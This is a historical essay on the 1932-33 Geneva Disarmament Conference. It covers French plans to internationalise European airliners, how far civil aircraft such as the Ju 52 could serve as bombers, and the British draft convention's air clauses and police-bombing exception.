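Bouché nevertheless felt "less than ever" that co-operation between national companies was the best arrangement for Europe. The average service already crossed three countries, and faster aircraft would cross more. New fleets would cost 400 to 500 million francs, which companies could afford more easily if they shared aircraft as well as receipts. He also doubted that pools made airlines less competitive. Luft Hansa complained that pools gave traffic to foreigners, but it welcomed the chance to spend the savings on more ambitious routes.

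His argument for a "denationalised company" was therefore partly political. Even if airlines could cover their costs, he thought, the governments of a divided Europe could hardly let them expand freely while aircraft on peaceful flights "may also carry out other missions". He concluded that experts could not solve this problem. The League's studies did not lead to a joint airline, and Bouché judged that the European network at the end of 1934 was "just as far away from independence" from subsidy as it had been two years earlier.

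### Did states keep their sovereign rights?

France maintained that its scheme "does not affect the essential sovereign rights of States", and some of its provisions respected those rights. Airfields would remain state property, and each government would negotiate the charges for their use. Governments could keep their prohibited areas but would have to try to find the airlines a route around them. National offices could still test aircraft and crews on a Union's behalf.

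The delegation also claimed that it was merely extending principles that many countries had already accepted in air conventions. Those conventions did provide for common safety rules and for foreign airliners to cross frontiers freely, but they left aircraft on national registers and in national or private ownership. They contained nothing like the Unions' monopoly of large airliners or the League's right to requisition them.

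The right of requisition, which France kept from its February plan, is the hardest part of the scheme to reconcile with this claim. Governments would still have to promise not to take the aircraft themselves, and France made no exception for self-defence. The February plan let a state that had been bombed take back the military aircraft it had pledged to the League, but the state could not take an airliner on its own aerodrome unless the League agreed. Most governments would have considered it an essential right to use everything on their territory to resist an invasion.

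France could have answered that every disarmament treaty limits what a state may do in its own defence, and that a few dozen airliners mattered less than the bombers its neighbours would give up. That is a reasonable case for accepting the scheme, but a state that joined would still lose some of its freedom to defend itself.

The voting rules would have determined how much control governments lost in peacetime. The Assembly and Council were to decide "under conditions to be determined". If decisions had to be unanimous, no state could have lost a route against its will, but any member could have blocked the network. With majority voting, the Unions could have closed wasteful lines, including ones a government considered vital. The savings France promised probably required majority voting, but its assurance about sovereignty was much easier to believe if every state had a veto.

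### Aircraft and crews at the outbreak of war

France also left the terms of League supervision to be settled later, so supervision could have meant anything from an annual report to daily control over where the aircraft were. The proposal was unclear about when the League could requisition aircraft. The preface linked this right to Article 16, which applied once a member had gone to war, but the clause itself gave the League a "permanent right" with no stated trigger. The clause covered "all the aircraft of the Unions", but France did not make clear whether this included aircraft that a Union had transferred to an operating company.

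The timing was important because France had proposed no rule about where the fleet would be based, so the aircraft would have been wherever the timetable put them. According to Bouché, Berlin had 42 scheduled passenger arrivals and departures a day in the summer of 1932 and 14 in winter. Since most services flew by day, aircraft would normally have spent the night at one end of their route. A German government planning an attack could have chosen a summer night, when more airliners would have been at Berlin than in winter.

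It would also have owned the aerodrome. The mechanics and some of the pilots would probably have been German. If the League had ordered French or Dutch pilots to fly the aircraft out, they would have had to get past the airport guards. The League could have reduced this risk by limiting the number of aircraft that stayed overnight in any one country, or by suspending flights to a country that seemed to be preparing for war. France proposed neither measure, and the second would have required the League to act on suspicion, before any country had broken the Covenant.

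## Whether an airliner could be turned into a bomber

Seizing an airliner would have been worthwhile only if the government that took it could use it as a bomber. France treated it as obvious that it could. Its April memorandum, which the League of Nations printed for delegates, held that a civil aircraft became a military one as soon as somebody put weapons on it. This is hard to dispute as a definition, but the case for internationalisation depended on the stronger claim that converted airliners could do serious damage. An airliner that could drop bombs might still fail to reach its target, hit anything or return.

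### The dispute at Geneva

Both sides could cite earlier experts, since the subcommittee of 1926 and the Brussels committee of 1927 had disagreed about how useful civil aircraft would be in war. But according to the French memorandum, the Preparatory Commission and the conference's Air Commission had agreed that any limit on air forces depended on measures to stop countries from using civil aviation for war. Governments could accept this and still disagree about whether those measures had to include ending national control of airliners.

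Germany wanted the conference to concentrate on air forces. In May 1932 its delegates asked the Air Commission to class all military aviation as offensive, and therefore subject to abolition or internationalisation. They pointed out that the Treaty of Versailles had abolished German military aviation because of its aggressive nature. The commission rejected the resolution by 22 votes to seven, as the Wanganui Chronicle's *Air Armaments* (1932) reported. It decided instead that all air armaments could be used offensively to some extent, without ruling out their defensive uses. The decision did not commit members to a view on which aircraft were the most dangerous.

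The German argument from Versailles was effective against the Allies, who had imposed the ban. But it relied on a distinction between civil and military aircraft that Allied experts could not draw in 1919. Germany needed that distinction because it had a large airline and no air force. France had as much reason to deny it, with a large air force of its own and a German airline next door. These interests explain why the two countries disagreed, but they don't show how useful a converted airliner would have been.

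### What a conversion required

To turn an airliner into a bomber, mechanics would have had to fit bomb racks and a release mechanism, under the wings or inside the cabin. The bomb aimer needed a sight and a clear view downwards, which might mean cutting a hole in the floor. The aircraft also needed guns and positions to fire them from. A workshop with the parts in stock could probably have done all this in days. A crew without time for this work could have pushed bombs out of the door, but would have had little chance of hitting anything smaller than a town.

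The weight of bombs an airliner could carry depended on the length of the flight. An aircraft's useful load is everything it can lift beyond its own empty weight, including fuel, crew, equipment and cargo, so extra fuel leaves less weight for bombs. Argentina's reply to the Air Commission, which the League of Nations published in a collection in May 1932, gives the example of Pan American's Commodore flying boat, which operated there with a useful load of 2,727 kg. On an ordinary flight, fuel and oil took up 900 kg of this, and the crew and equipment 649 kg, which left 1,178 kg for passengers and goods.

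The Commodore normally carried 300 American gallons of petrol, but its tanks held 640. Petrol weighs about 2.7 kg a gallon, so filling the tanks would have cut the cabin load to roughly 260 kg under Pan American's cautious weight limit. The American authorities allowed the aircraft a useful load of 3,450 kg, which was enough for full tanks and nearly a ton in the cabin. An air force in wartime would probably have loaded it to that limit or beyond.

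Trained bomber crews would have been harder to provide than bomb racks. Britain had 315 licensed public transport pilots at the end of 1931, and the United States had about 8,500 pilots whose licences allowed commercial flying. Many of them could navigate over long distances, and some flew at night, when a slow bomber would have been safest. The United States had lit about 30,000 km of its air routes for night flying, France 2,578 km and Germany 1,600 km. But airline pilots had no practice in aiming bombs or flying under fire, and an enemy would have turned off the beacons on its routes.

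Some governments brought civil and military flying closer together than they acknowledged. Belgium told the commission that it kept the two entirely separate, but it also reported paying its civil flying schools for helping to train military pilots. Others, with no apparent military purpose, encouraged airlines to buy the kind of aircraft that would have made the best bombers. The United States, for example, paid air mail contractors extra for night flying, for passenger capacity and for using aeroplanes with several engines, all of which made sense for a safe and regular mail service.

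### How many aircraft there were

In March 1932 the Air Commission sent out two questionnaires to try to establish the size of the problem. One covered how each country organised and subsidised its civil aviation. The other covered every commercial aircraft that could carry four or more people, including its engine power, useful load, fuel capacity and the space in its freight compartments. The League's transport organisation had drafted these questions for another purpose, and they did not include unladen weight, the one figure on which the French plan depended.

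The countries that mattered most gave the least information. Germany approved of the detailed questionnaire but said that its records did not match the headings, and that it did not have to provide the figures until a convention on the subject was in force. The United States had no data in the required form. Neither the main collection of replies nor the League of Nations' *Addendum to the Collection of Replies to the Questionnaires* (1932) includes a French reply to the detailed questionnaire. The table below therefore uses Bouché's figures from the late 1920s for the French and German airlines.

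| Country | Civil aircraft reported to the commission | Airline aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 10,673, of which 7,547 licensed | 561 |
| United Kingdom | 924 | 35 |
| France | About 445 private and club touring aeroplanes | About 360 (Bouché) |
| Germany | No count | About 200 (Bouché) |

The American total was much larger than the others, but most of the aircraft were small. More than four-fifths of the aeroplanes that American officials could classify by type were landplanes with four seats or fewer. Officials thought that no more than 1,500 of the roughly 3,100 unlicensed aircraft were fit for use. But 885 American landplanes had closed cabins with at least five seats, more than the airlines' whole fleet. A limit on large aircraft might therefore have affected dealers, businesses and private owners as well as airlines.

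Britain gave the fullest answer, including unladen weights, which the commission had not requested. It listed 48 commercial aircraft with room for four or more people, including the crew. The next table applies several possible weight limits to these aircraft, in metric tons. The lowest comes from a proposal by eight powers to limit military aircraft to 1,600 kg, which a British member of parliament cited in December 1932 (Hansard, 1932). If the conference had adopted that proposal, the limit for civil aircraft would have had to match the military one.

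| Limit on unladen weight | British aircraft above the limit | Their share of the 48 aircraft's commercial load |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 tons | 40 | 96% |
| 3 tons | 34 | 91% |
| 5 tons | 21 | 70% |
| 8 tons | 11 | 44% |

Commercial load means passengers and goods, the part of the useful load that bombs could most easily have replaced. A 3-ton limit would have covered nine-tenths of it while restricting fewer than one in twenty British civil aircraft. This is strong evidence that the French idea was practical, because an international service could have taken over the large machines without affecting flying clubs or most private owners. Italy proposed a military limit of only 650 kg, which would have covered all 48 if applied to civil aircraft.

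Together the 48 aircraft could lift about 60 tons of passengers and goods. If all of them had carried bombs instead, a single raid would have delivered about a fifth of what German aircraft dropped on England during the entire First World War. Britain could not have assembled such a raid at short notice, since some aircraft would have been under repair and others on the routes to Karachi and Cape Town. Belgium would have had a similar problem, because 18 of its 50 larger commercial aircraft were in the Congo.

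### Why weight was a poor measure

The British figures show how France's weight test would have worked, and whether adding its suggested limit on engine power would have helped. Britain identified its aircraft by letter. The table below lists the six types closest to a 3-ton limit.

| British type | Unladen weight | Useful load | Engine power |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 2.9 tons | 1.8 tons | 645 hp |
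| K | 3.1 tons | 1.5 tons | 900 hp |
| M | 3.2 tons | 1.1 tons | 840 hp |
| J | 3.3 tons | 1.2 tons | 920 hp |
| I | 3.6 tons | 2.6 tons | 1,260 hp |
| N | 3.7 tons | 1.4 tons | 710 hp |

Under the limit, an airline could have kept type O, although it could lift a heavier load than four of the five types that would have been transferred to the international service. Types I and J weighed almost the same, but type I could lift twice as much as type J. A limit on engine power would also have left type O with the airlines, because it had the least powerful engines of the six. Such a limit might have helped with small, fast aircraft such as the Hawker Hart, a light bomber with an engine of about 500 horsepower.

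These errors were few. If the conference had set a limit of 1.5 tons on useful load instead of 3 tons on unladen weight, it would have covered 32 of the British aircraft instead of 34, and the two limits would have classified only six of the 48 differently. For the aircraft that existed in 1932, weight was a reasonable guide to carrying capacity.

A weight limit would have been a worse guide to the aircraft that manufacturers built afterwards. Type I could lift 72% of its empty weight and type M only 33%. An aircraft weighing just under 3 tons with type I's ratio would have carried a useful load of nearly 2.2 tons, twice that of type M, and any airline could have bought it. The limit would also have given manufacturers a new reason to build such an aircraft. The conference would have had to keep lowering the limit as construction improved, reopening the negotiations each time.

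Useful load was also a flawed measure, because it depended on official definitions and safety rules, which a government could change or ignore in a war. The Brazilian government's list in the League's addendum gave most of its Commodores a useful load of 1,741 kg, about half the American figure, probably because it did not count fuel. Belgium had 17 nine-passenger aircraft of 690 horsepower, with permitted loads ranging from 1,385 to 1,837 kg. An inspector could instead check empty weight with a set of scales. Proposals to limit training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model, rest on a similar hope of simple measurement.

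The British government also favoured weight as a test. Its proposals of July 1932, printed in Hansard, included a strict limit on the unladen weight of military and naval aircraft. But neither weight nor useful load measures speed, and a converted airliner's chance of surviving against fighters depended heavily on speed.

### Airliners as bombers, 1936 to 1940

The best-known test was the three-engined Junkers Ju 52, an airliner that first flew in the early months of the conference. It weighed nearly 6 tons empty, so it would have exceeded a limit of 3 or even 5 tons. Luft Hansa bought it as a passenger aircraft, and Germany's new air force, which remained secret until 1935, ordered a bomber version as a stopgap. This version had two gun positions and could carry up to 1.5 tons of bombs. The air force received about 450 of them in 1934 and 1935. These bombers were newly built, and Luft Hansa's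 own fleet supplied only a small part of German bombing strength.

Germany sent 20 Ju 52s to General Franco soon after the Spanish Civil War began in July 1936. They were most important as transports, carrying some 13,000 soldiers from Morocco to Spain by October. In August crews also used them to bomb and damage the Republican battleship *Jaime I*. That November Germany sent its Condor Legion, an air contingent with about 30 Ju 52 bombers, which took part in the attacks on Madrid.

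The Ju 52 was effective until it met modern fighters. Its top speed was about 275 km/h, while the Soviet I-16 fighters that reached the Republic that autumn could exceed 440 km/h. The Germans soon had to use it mainly at night, and during 1937 they replaced it with the Heinkel He 111 and other faster bombers. It could still devastate a place without air defences, as in April 1937, when Ju 52s made up most of the force that bombed Guernica.

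By 1939 the Ju 52 was far behind the latest bombers. The He 111 could reach about 400 km/h with a bomb load of up to 2 tons, and the best fighters flew at more than 550 km/h. A newer airliner, the American Douglas DC-3, was only slightly slower than the He 111, so the bomber's main advantages were now its bomb bay, its gun positions and a structure designed for war. Germany learned how much structure mattered in 1940, when it used a military version of the Focke-Wulf Condor airliner to attack shipping and the fuselages of several broke on landing.

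On this record, the Brussels experts were partly right to expect civil and military aircraft to grow apart. But they had assumed that designers would have different aims for each. Heinkel designed the He 111 for both uses, and Luft Hansa flew a passenger version from 1936, so an inspector at a civil aerodrome could have found a bomber fitted with passenger seats.

### With and without air forces

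Converted airliners could add only modestly to an existing bomber force, and they were very vulnerable to good fighters. The danger in 1932 was somewhat greater than the Spanish evidence suggests, because fighters were slower then and had no radar to direct them. Even so, as long as France kept its own fighters, it had less to fear from Luft Hansa than its memorandum implied.

If air forces had been abolished, the Ju 52 would have been among the best bombers left in the world, and with no fighters to intercept it, only guns on the ground could have stopped it. The nearest examples are the bombings of Guernica and Warsaw. In September 1939, when Poland had few fighters left, German crews bombed Warsaw by shovelling incendiaries out of the doors of Ju 52 transports. The method was inaccurate, but accuracy mattered little against a target as large as a city.

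Both attacks also depended on an air force that had trained the crews, supplied the bombs and driven off the enemy's fighters. Under a ban, a government that had really disbanded its air force would have had to collect bombs and train bomb-aimers in secret, as Germany had trained military pilots in the Soviet Union. Conversion would therefore have been harder in a disarmed world, although each successful conversion would have mattered more.

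Airliners alone probably could not have delivered a knock-out blow. Bouché estimated that all of Europe's airliners together could lift only about 500 tons, and no government controlled all of them, whereas Groves had imagined thousands of bombers. But a raid that dropped 20 or 30 tons on an undefended capital could still have killed many people and caused panic, so governments had reason enough to want a safeguard before they gave up their fighters.

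Germany's experience with the Ju 52 also suggests that France was concentrating on the wrong part of the industry. The German air force received 450 bombers in two years, equal to nearly three-quarters of the number of airliners in Europe. Junkers could build them because it already knew how to build a large aeroplane and had the factory to do it. The French scheme would have left such factories in national hands.

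## Proposals to abolish military aviation, 1932 to 1933

Within five weeks of the conference's opening, six governments had proposed to abolish military aviation: Denmark, Germany, Hejaz (now part of Saudi Arabia), Hungary, Spain and Sweden. Others wanted to abolish only bombers, or to keep their aircraft but ban bombing. The League of Nations' *Co-ordinating Table of the Draft Convention and of the Propositions* (1932), dated 9 March, compiled these proposals. The table below gives the main ones, with what each government proposed for civil aviation.

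| Government | Military aviation | Civil aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | Abolish | Internationalise |
| Denmark, Sweden | Abolish, and ban manufacture and training | Internationalise, or place under strict international control |
| Germany | Abolish | Ban weapons, military fittings and military training |
| Hungary, Hejaz | Abolish | No proposal |
| Belgium | Abolish bombers | Internationalise |
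| Switzerland | Abolish bombers | Place under international control |
| Austria, China, Italy, Portugal | Abolish bombers | No proposal |
| Soviet Union | Cut by up to half | Ban weapons and military fittings |
| Netherlands | Ban bombing | No proposal |
| United Kingdom | Study the problem of bombing | No proposal |

Germany proposed a list of prohibitions instead of international ownership or control. No state could arm a civil aircraft, fit it with bomb sights or release gear, or train soldiers and sailors in civil flying. Military authorities could not deal with civil aviation for military purposes. Germany was already subject to similar rules, so it would have given up very little, and Luft Hansa would have remained German.

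The governments that wanted to abolish only bombers had less reason to worry about airliners, because they would have kept their fighters. Belgium still asked for civil aviation to be internationalised. Italy, with a much larger air force, made no proposal about airlines.

### The Hoover plan and the July resolution

On 22 June 1932 Hugh Gibson, an American delegate, presented a plan from President Herbert Hoover to cut the world's armaments by nearly a third. Hoover wanted to make defence easier by removing the weapons that most helped an attacker. He proposed to abolish tanks, large mobile guns and bombers, and to prohibit all bombing from the air. Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union welcomed the plan, while Britain and France had reservations. Hoover proposed nothing for civil aviation, although the United States had by far the most civil aircraft.

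On 23 July the General Commission, in which every delegation had a seat, adopted a resolution recording what the conference had agreed before its summer break. Three months later, Salvador de Madariaga's *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces* (1932) explained to the conference's steering committee what the resolution required. Madariaga was the Spanish delegate and the committee's rapporteur on air questions. States had accepted an absolute ban on air attacks against civilians. They had also accepted the abolition of all bombing among themselves, but only if they could agree on measures to make that rule effective.

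Under some of these measures, states would limit the number and types of aircraft in their air forces. Under the others, governments would regulate civil aviation and publish full information about it, and any civil aircraft that exceeded agreed limits would come under an "international regime" strict enough to prevent its misuse. The word "regime" suited both France, which could take it to mean an international airline, and Britain, which could take it to mean inspection. The resolution also exempted "certain regions where such a regime is not suitable" without naming them, so any government that disliked the idea could argue that its own region was exempt.

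De Madariaga thought the ban on attacking civilians would be "purely theoretical" unless states also gave up bombing or confined it to military targets. He had good reason to think so, since an air force that kept its bombers could always claim to have aimed at a military target.

However, the conditional promise to abolish bombing depended on supervision and on the international regime, and hardly anyone had started work on either. Before the summer, a subcommittee of the Air Commission had drafted rules on civil aircraft, personnel, subsidies and publicity, but it had not yet dealt with these two subjects. De Madariaga suggested that a new Air Committee take them up together with the limits on air forces.

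The resolution passed by 41 votes to two, with eight abstentions. Germany and the Soviet Union voted against it. Germany's main complaint was that the resolution did not recognise equality of rights. In *The Story of International Relations, Part Two*, the historian Jo-Anne Pemberton quotes an early statement of the German position, made in London in November 1931 by the Berlin professor Otto Hoetzsch. He wanted all states to disarm "on the same basis and by the same methods", and warned that young Germans felt an insult to their state more keenly than an insult to a man. Germany stayed away from the conference until 11 December 1932, when Britain, France, Italy and the United States accepted the principle of equality within a system that gave security to all.

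### Baldwin's speech and the French plan of November

While Germany was absent, Britain and France returned to the question of airliners. On 10 November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, the Conservative leader and the most powerful man in Ramsay MacDonald's coalition government, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". He thought the only defence was to attack, which meant killing the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy could kill one's own.

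People remember the speech for this pessimism, but Baldwin also discussed disarmament. He had lost patience with attempts at Geneva to limit the size of aircraft or forbid the bombing of civilians, because he did not expect a country at war to respect such rules. He would have liked to abolish air forces altogether, but civil aircraft could still be used as bombers. He complained that people spoke of "international control" without knowing what it meant, and urged governments to find out whether they could control civil aviation well enough to make abolition safe.

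Four days later the centre-left government that had replaced Tardieu's presented a new French plan. In the League of Nations' *Memorandum by the French Delegation* (1932), France accepted the abolition of bombers and bombing on the conditions of the July resolution. Its other air proposals applied mainly to Europe. A European Air Transport Union would give an international body "the management and supervision" of public air transport on the continent. This kept only the European part of the worldwide scheme that France had described in April. The memorandum no longer mentioned a League right to requisition the airliners.

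France also wanted the League to have air units with more powerful aircraft than any national air force, ready to act at once against a state that broke the rules. It described two ways to create them. In the first, each state would keep a specialised air unit and part of its army at the League's disposal. In the second, which France presented as the more ambitious, states would hand their bombers to a permanent League air force. The League would recruit volunteers of different nationalities for this force under a quota system.

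These volunteers filled a gap in the Tardieu plan, because a government would have had trouble recalling a squadron whose crews were mostly foreign. But the memorandum did not settle where the squadrons would be based, and a host country could still have tried to seize them on the ground.

The new plan was also clearer about who would decide whether an attack had happened. The League Council would order assistance once it had established that foreign forces had attacked or invaded a member's territory, and a majority vote would be enough. The Council would appoint a commission in each country, drawn from the foreign diplomats and military attachés already posted there, to help it establish the facts quickly. If a government claimed that its neighbour had bombed one of its towns, foreign officers could inspect the town. This would have made a false claim much riskier than under the Tardieu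 plan, although the Council would still have needed time to meet and vote.

France asked all the great air powers of Europe, "continental and non-continental", to join the air arrangements, which in practice meant that it wanted Britain. It also insisted that its proposals formed "one indivisible whole", so a government could not adopt the European airline without also accepting the promises of military help. The British cabinet had rejected new European guarantees a year earlier, so this condition made the airline harder for it to accept.

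### What Britain offered

On 17 November 1932 Britain said it would agree to abolish all military and naval aircraft, and bombing with them, if governments could find an effective way to control civil aviation. This went further than the French plan, which would have let countries keep their fighters and reconnaissance aircraft. It also went well beyond Britain's position in February, when the government had asked only for a study of bombing.

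The offer depended on what Britain meant by control, and British ministers did not use the word consistently. In June 1935 Tom Williams, a Labour member of parliament, asked Anthony Eden, a minister who had often represented Britain at Geneva, whether the government had ever proposed to internationalise civil aviation. According to Hansard (1935), Eden referred him to the White Papers of November 1932, March 1933 and January 1934, and said that these proposals concerned "supervision or international control of civil aviation, not internationalisation". When Williams asked whether this meant the government had never proposed internationalisation, Eden told him to study the answer before concluding that.

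Eden's last remark was evasive, but he had already drawn the distinction plainly. Britain had offered to give up the Royal Air Force in return for a system that would leave airliners with their national owners. It had not worked out such a system when it made the offer, and left other governments to find out whether an effective one existed.

Some people in Britain worried about control too. In May 1933 J. T. C. Moore-Brabazon, a Conservative member of parliament and pioneer aviator, asked MacDonald to promise that the government would not accept control without consulting the House. MacDonald gave no such promise and referred him to the published British proposals (Hansard, 1933).

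### The Air Committee of 1933

The General Commission debated the British offer on 16 February 1933. Eden, then a junior minister at the Foreign Office, warned that unregulated air development would "bring stark tragedy in its train", according to the Evening Post's *British Proposals* (1933). He argued that governments could not abolish air forces or remove the threat of bombing without international control of civil aviation. Gibson replied that such control was "neither feasible nor desirable" for the United States because of its geographical position.

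Gibson refused international control, a weaker measure than the internationalisation France wanted. His argument from geography had some force. An American airliner of 1933 could not have carried bombs across the Atlantic, so European countries had little to fear from leaving American companies uncontrolled. The July resolution had already allowed for exempt regions. But Britain was proposing to abolish every air force, including those of the United States and Japan, and a country that kept a large uncontrolled civil fleet would then have been the strongest air power in its region. If the United States could refuse control, Japan could ask for the same treatment. China and the Soviet Union would have had good reason to object, since Japanese aircraft had bombed Chinese cities in 1931 and 1932.

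Other countries outside Europe also wanted to put their case separately. The U.S. State Department's *Index* to its diplomatic papers for 1933 records that the United States and India approved Canada's draft of a statement by non-European powers on the control of civil aviation. No country was more exposed to American airliners than Canada, so its drafting of the statement suggests that it did not regard them as a threat.

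The commission passed the question to a new Air Committee under Madariaga. The committee had to determine whether governments could agree on effective international control and apply it universally, according to the Hawera Star's *Air Control Plans* (1933). Universal application was already unlikely after Gibson's speech. Arthur Henderson, the conference's president, hoped the committee would finish in two weeks, the Auckland Star's *Committee to Inquire* (1933) reported.

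Newspapers put the membership at 18 powers. In December 1933 Simon gave parliament a list of 20, including all the great powers, and described their responses to the French proposal for an international air police. Hansard (1933) records that only eight delegations, including the French, spoke about it. The Belgian delegate was fairly favourable. Those of Britain, Germany, India, the Netherlands, Norway and Yugoslavia "did not commit themselves" and raised doubts and queries. The American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet delegates did not speak on it.

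International airlines seem to have had more support. In a letter to The Spectator in May 1935, a reader claimed that more than half the delegations had been willing to accept a sound plan for internationalisation if it made complete air disarmament possible. The reader named ten: Belgium, Czechoslovakia, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Spain, Sweden, Turkey and Yugoslavia. Ten would have been a majority of 18 members but only half of 20. The letter is weak evidence by itself, since its writer wanted the government to revive the committee, but the claim is plausible for the four listed countries that had already proposed internationalisation in 1932.

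If the letter is right, the Netherlands, Norway and Yugoslavia accepted international airlines in principle but doubted that an international air police was wise. That would have been a reasonable position for a small country, because a joint airline would have taken away some of its independence in transport, while a League air force might have drawn it into a war. But France is the only great power on the list. The table below shows what the seven largest powers had put on record by the end of May 1933.

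| Power | Air forces and bombing | Civil aviation |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Abolish air forces if control proves effective, but keep bombing for police purposes | Supervision or international control |
| France | Abolish national bombers and give the League an air force | International management in Europe |
| Germany | Abolish air forces | Strict rules against military use |
| United States | Abolish bombers and all bombing | No international control of its own aviation |
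| Italy | Abolish bombers | No proposal in the 1932 table |
| Soviet Union | Cut air forces by up to half | Ban weapons and military fittings |
| Japan | Ban the bombing of civilians | No proposal in the 1932 table |

All these powers had accepted some restriction on military aircraft or their use. They disagreed much more about airliners. The French wanted an international body to run the service, while the Americans would not accept even international supervision. A European agreement might have avoided the American objection, but Britain and France would still have had to choose between supervising airlines and managing them jointly.

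The committee never finished its work. Sir Philip Sassoon, the junior air minister, told parliament in 1936 that the conference's air body had last met on 17 March 1933 (Hansard, 1936). He called it the Air Commission, but he probably meant Madariaga's committee, given the date and the question he was answering. The Spectator's correspondent also dated the last meeting to March, but Geoffrey Mander, a Liberal MP, dated it to April. If Sassoon was right, the committee last met the day after MacDonald presented a complete British draft of a disarmament convention, which gave the problem of civil aviation to a different body.

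### The British draft convention

MacDonald introduced the draft on 16 March 1933, when the conference seemed close to collapse. The draft was the first full text to contain proposed figures for the main countries' forces. Its air clauses, Articles 34 to 41, appear in the League of Nations' *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation* (1933).

Article 34 would have banned all air bombing, with an exception for police action "in certain outlying regions". Article 35 postponed the abolition of air forces. The convention would create a Permanent Disarmament Commission, which would begin work at once on a scheme to abolish all military and naval aircraft. The scheme "must be dependent on the effective supervision of civil aviation". If the commission found effective supervision impossible, it would instead calculate the minimum number of aircraft that each country needed for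 its safety. It would report to a second disarmament conference. Meanwhile, the measures on civil aviation in an annex would apply in any case.

Britain had thus turned its November offer into a study. This was a sensible response to the disagreement in the Air Committee, and it allowed states to begin reductions without waiting for an answer. But it also let a government sign the convention, keep its air force and later argue that supervision was impossible. The draft did not define "effective" supervision, and governments that wanted to keep their aircraft would have had good reason to set a high standard.

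Article 36 capped how many military aeroplanes each country could keep in commission by the end of the convention's term. A country could hold another 25% in immediate reserve.

| Limit | Countries |
|---|---|
| 500 | France, Italy, Japan, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States |
| 200 | Czechoslovakia, Poland, Spain, Yugoslavia |
| 150 | Belgium, Netherlands, Romania |
| 100 | China, Turkey |
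| 75 | Greece, Norway, Siam, Sweden, Switzerland |
| 50 | Denmark, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania |
| 25 | Finland, Portugal |

The table did not list Germany. Countries without military aircraft on 1 January 1933 could not acquire any, so Germany's limit was zero. France and its four eastern allies, Czechoslovakia, Poland, Romania and Yugoslavia, could together have kept 1,250 aeroplanes, or about 1,560 with reserves. On land, by contrast, MacDonald's draft gave Germany 200,000 soldiers, as many as France could station at home.

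Article 35 therefore mattered a great deal to Germany. If the commission had found a way to abolish air forces, Germany would have been equal because no country would have had one. If it had failed, the commission would have had to work out what aircraft "each" party needed, and Germany could have demanded a share. Either result would have suited Germany better than the figures in the table, but Germany would have had to wait until the second conference for it.

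Article 37 set a maximum unladen weight of 3 tons for military aeroplanes. States would have had to destroy at least half of their heavier aeroplanes by 30 June 1936 and the rest by the end of the convention's term. The same deadlines applied to aircraft above the numerical limits, though states could dispose of those in other ways. An annex defined unladen weight as the weight of an aeroplane ready to fly, without its crew, fuel, oil, cooling liquids or military equipment. This weight included permanent fittings for mounting equipment but excluded supplementary fuel tanks. A designer could therefore have used removable tanks to extend a bomber's range while keeping it under 3 tons.

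The limit would have removed the heaviest night bombers, such as Britain's Vickers Virginia. But the draft allowed exceptions for flying boats and troop-carriers, provided that governments reported the details every year. This was a serious loophole, because Britain could have kept the Royal Air Force's troop-carrier, the Vickers Victoria, which had the same wings as the Virginia and which crews could adapt for bombing.

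There was a similar gap between the military and civil rules. Most of Britain's larger commercial aircraft weighed more than 3 tons. Britain proposed to supervise airliners rather than internationalise them, so their owners could have kept flying them while the air force destroyed bombers of the same weight.

The draft contained no League air force either. If war broke out or threatened, any five parties could call a conference, as long as at least one of the seven great powers joined in the request. Its conclusions would need the agreement of every great power that was not a party to the dispute, and of a majority of the other states present. A single great power outside the dispute could thus have blocked a decision on who was responsible. The French plan of November would have let a majority of the League Council decide that an attack had occurred and order military help.

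### The quarrel over police bombing

The General Commission gave Article 34 its first reading at the end of May 1933, and the exception for police bombing "produced a storm", according to the Gisborne Times' *War from Air* (1933). Britain used aircraft to control the population in parts of its empire, including the North-West Frontier of India. Some delegates remarked sarcastically that Britain apparently wanted to reserve bombing for people inside a country's own frontiers, and wondered why remote regions should enjoy this fruit of civilisation when regions nearer the capital did not. Another speaker recalled what China had suffered from foreign air raids.

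The American delegate Hugh Wilson wanted the ban to be absolute and universal. He argued that people were coming to believe bombing was a crime, and that any exception would weaken the moral force of that belief. Rudolf Nadolny, the German delegate, promised that Germany would do everything possible to prevent the military use of civil aircraft. Neither country had much to lose, since Germany officially had no bombers and the United States did not depend on bombing to police distant territories.

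Eden defended the exception by arguing that, without aircraft, Britain would have to send large numbers of troops against rebellious tribes, and more people would be killed. He said that crews usually gave a warning before a raid, and that the warning was often enough. He did not expect Iraq, which had become independent of Britain the previous October, to give up the option of bombing. Britain was willing to name the regions where the exception would apply. He also reminded delegates that the British figures would halve the world's air forces.

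This argument was partly fair, since a ground expedition could kill more people than a raid on an evacuated village, and a list of regions would have prevented governments from extending the exception as they pleased. But Eden compared bombing only with a military expedition, although a government might also have negotiated with the tribes. A warning also did little to protect people who could not leave, or whose houses and animals the bombs would destroy.

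The exception also did not fit the rest of the British draft. If the Permanent Disarmament Commission had succeeded in abolishing all military aircraft, Britain would have had no aircraft for bombing tribesmen, unless it kept some under another name. A country that went on bombing in remote regions would also have kept the bombs and trained crews it needed to turn airliners into bombers. Inspectors would therefore have had a much harder task there than in a country without the exception.

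Henderson was still trying to save the bombing ban a year later. Time reported in May 1934 that he had taken a new version to Louis Barthou, the French foreign minister. This version kept the exception for frontier regions such as north-west India and Morocco, and added another for attacks on submarines. France had police problems in Morocco but also a large submarine fleet, and Barthou was not impressed.

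### Germany's departure and the adjournment

Hitler had become German Chancellor in January 1933, shortly before the Air Committee met. His government kept demanding equality at Geneva while it prepared a secret air force. Hermann Göring took charge of German aviation and chose Erhard Milch, a director of Luft Hansa, as his deputy. The appointment partly justified French fears about the airline, though Milch's main task was to have new military aircraft built.

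By the autumn, Britain, France and the United States had agreed that a period of supervision should come before the main reductions. On 14 October 1933 Simon explained this arrangement to the conference's steering committee. Under it, Germany would have had to wait about four years before acquiring any type of weapon that the Treaty of Versailles denied it. Later that day Germany telegraphed Henderson that it was leaving the conference, and announced that it would also leave the League.

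The delay gave Germany a real grievance, since the other powers had accepted the principle of equality ten months before. But supervision would also have threatened its secret rearmament. Inspectors who visited German aircraft factories and flying schools in 1934 would probably have found evidence of the new air force. Germany would therefore probably not have stayed long under any convention that other governments could enforce.

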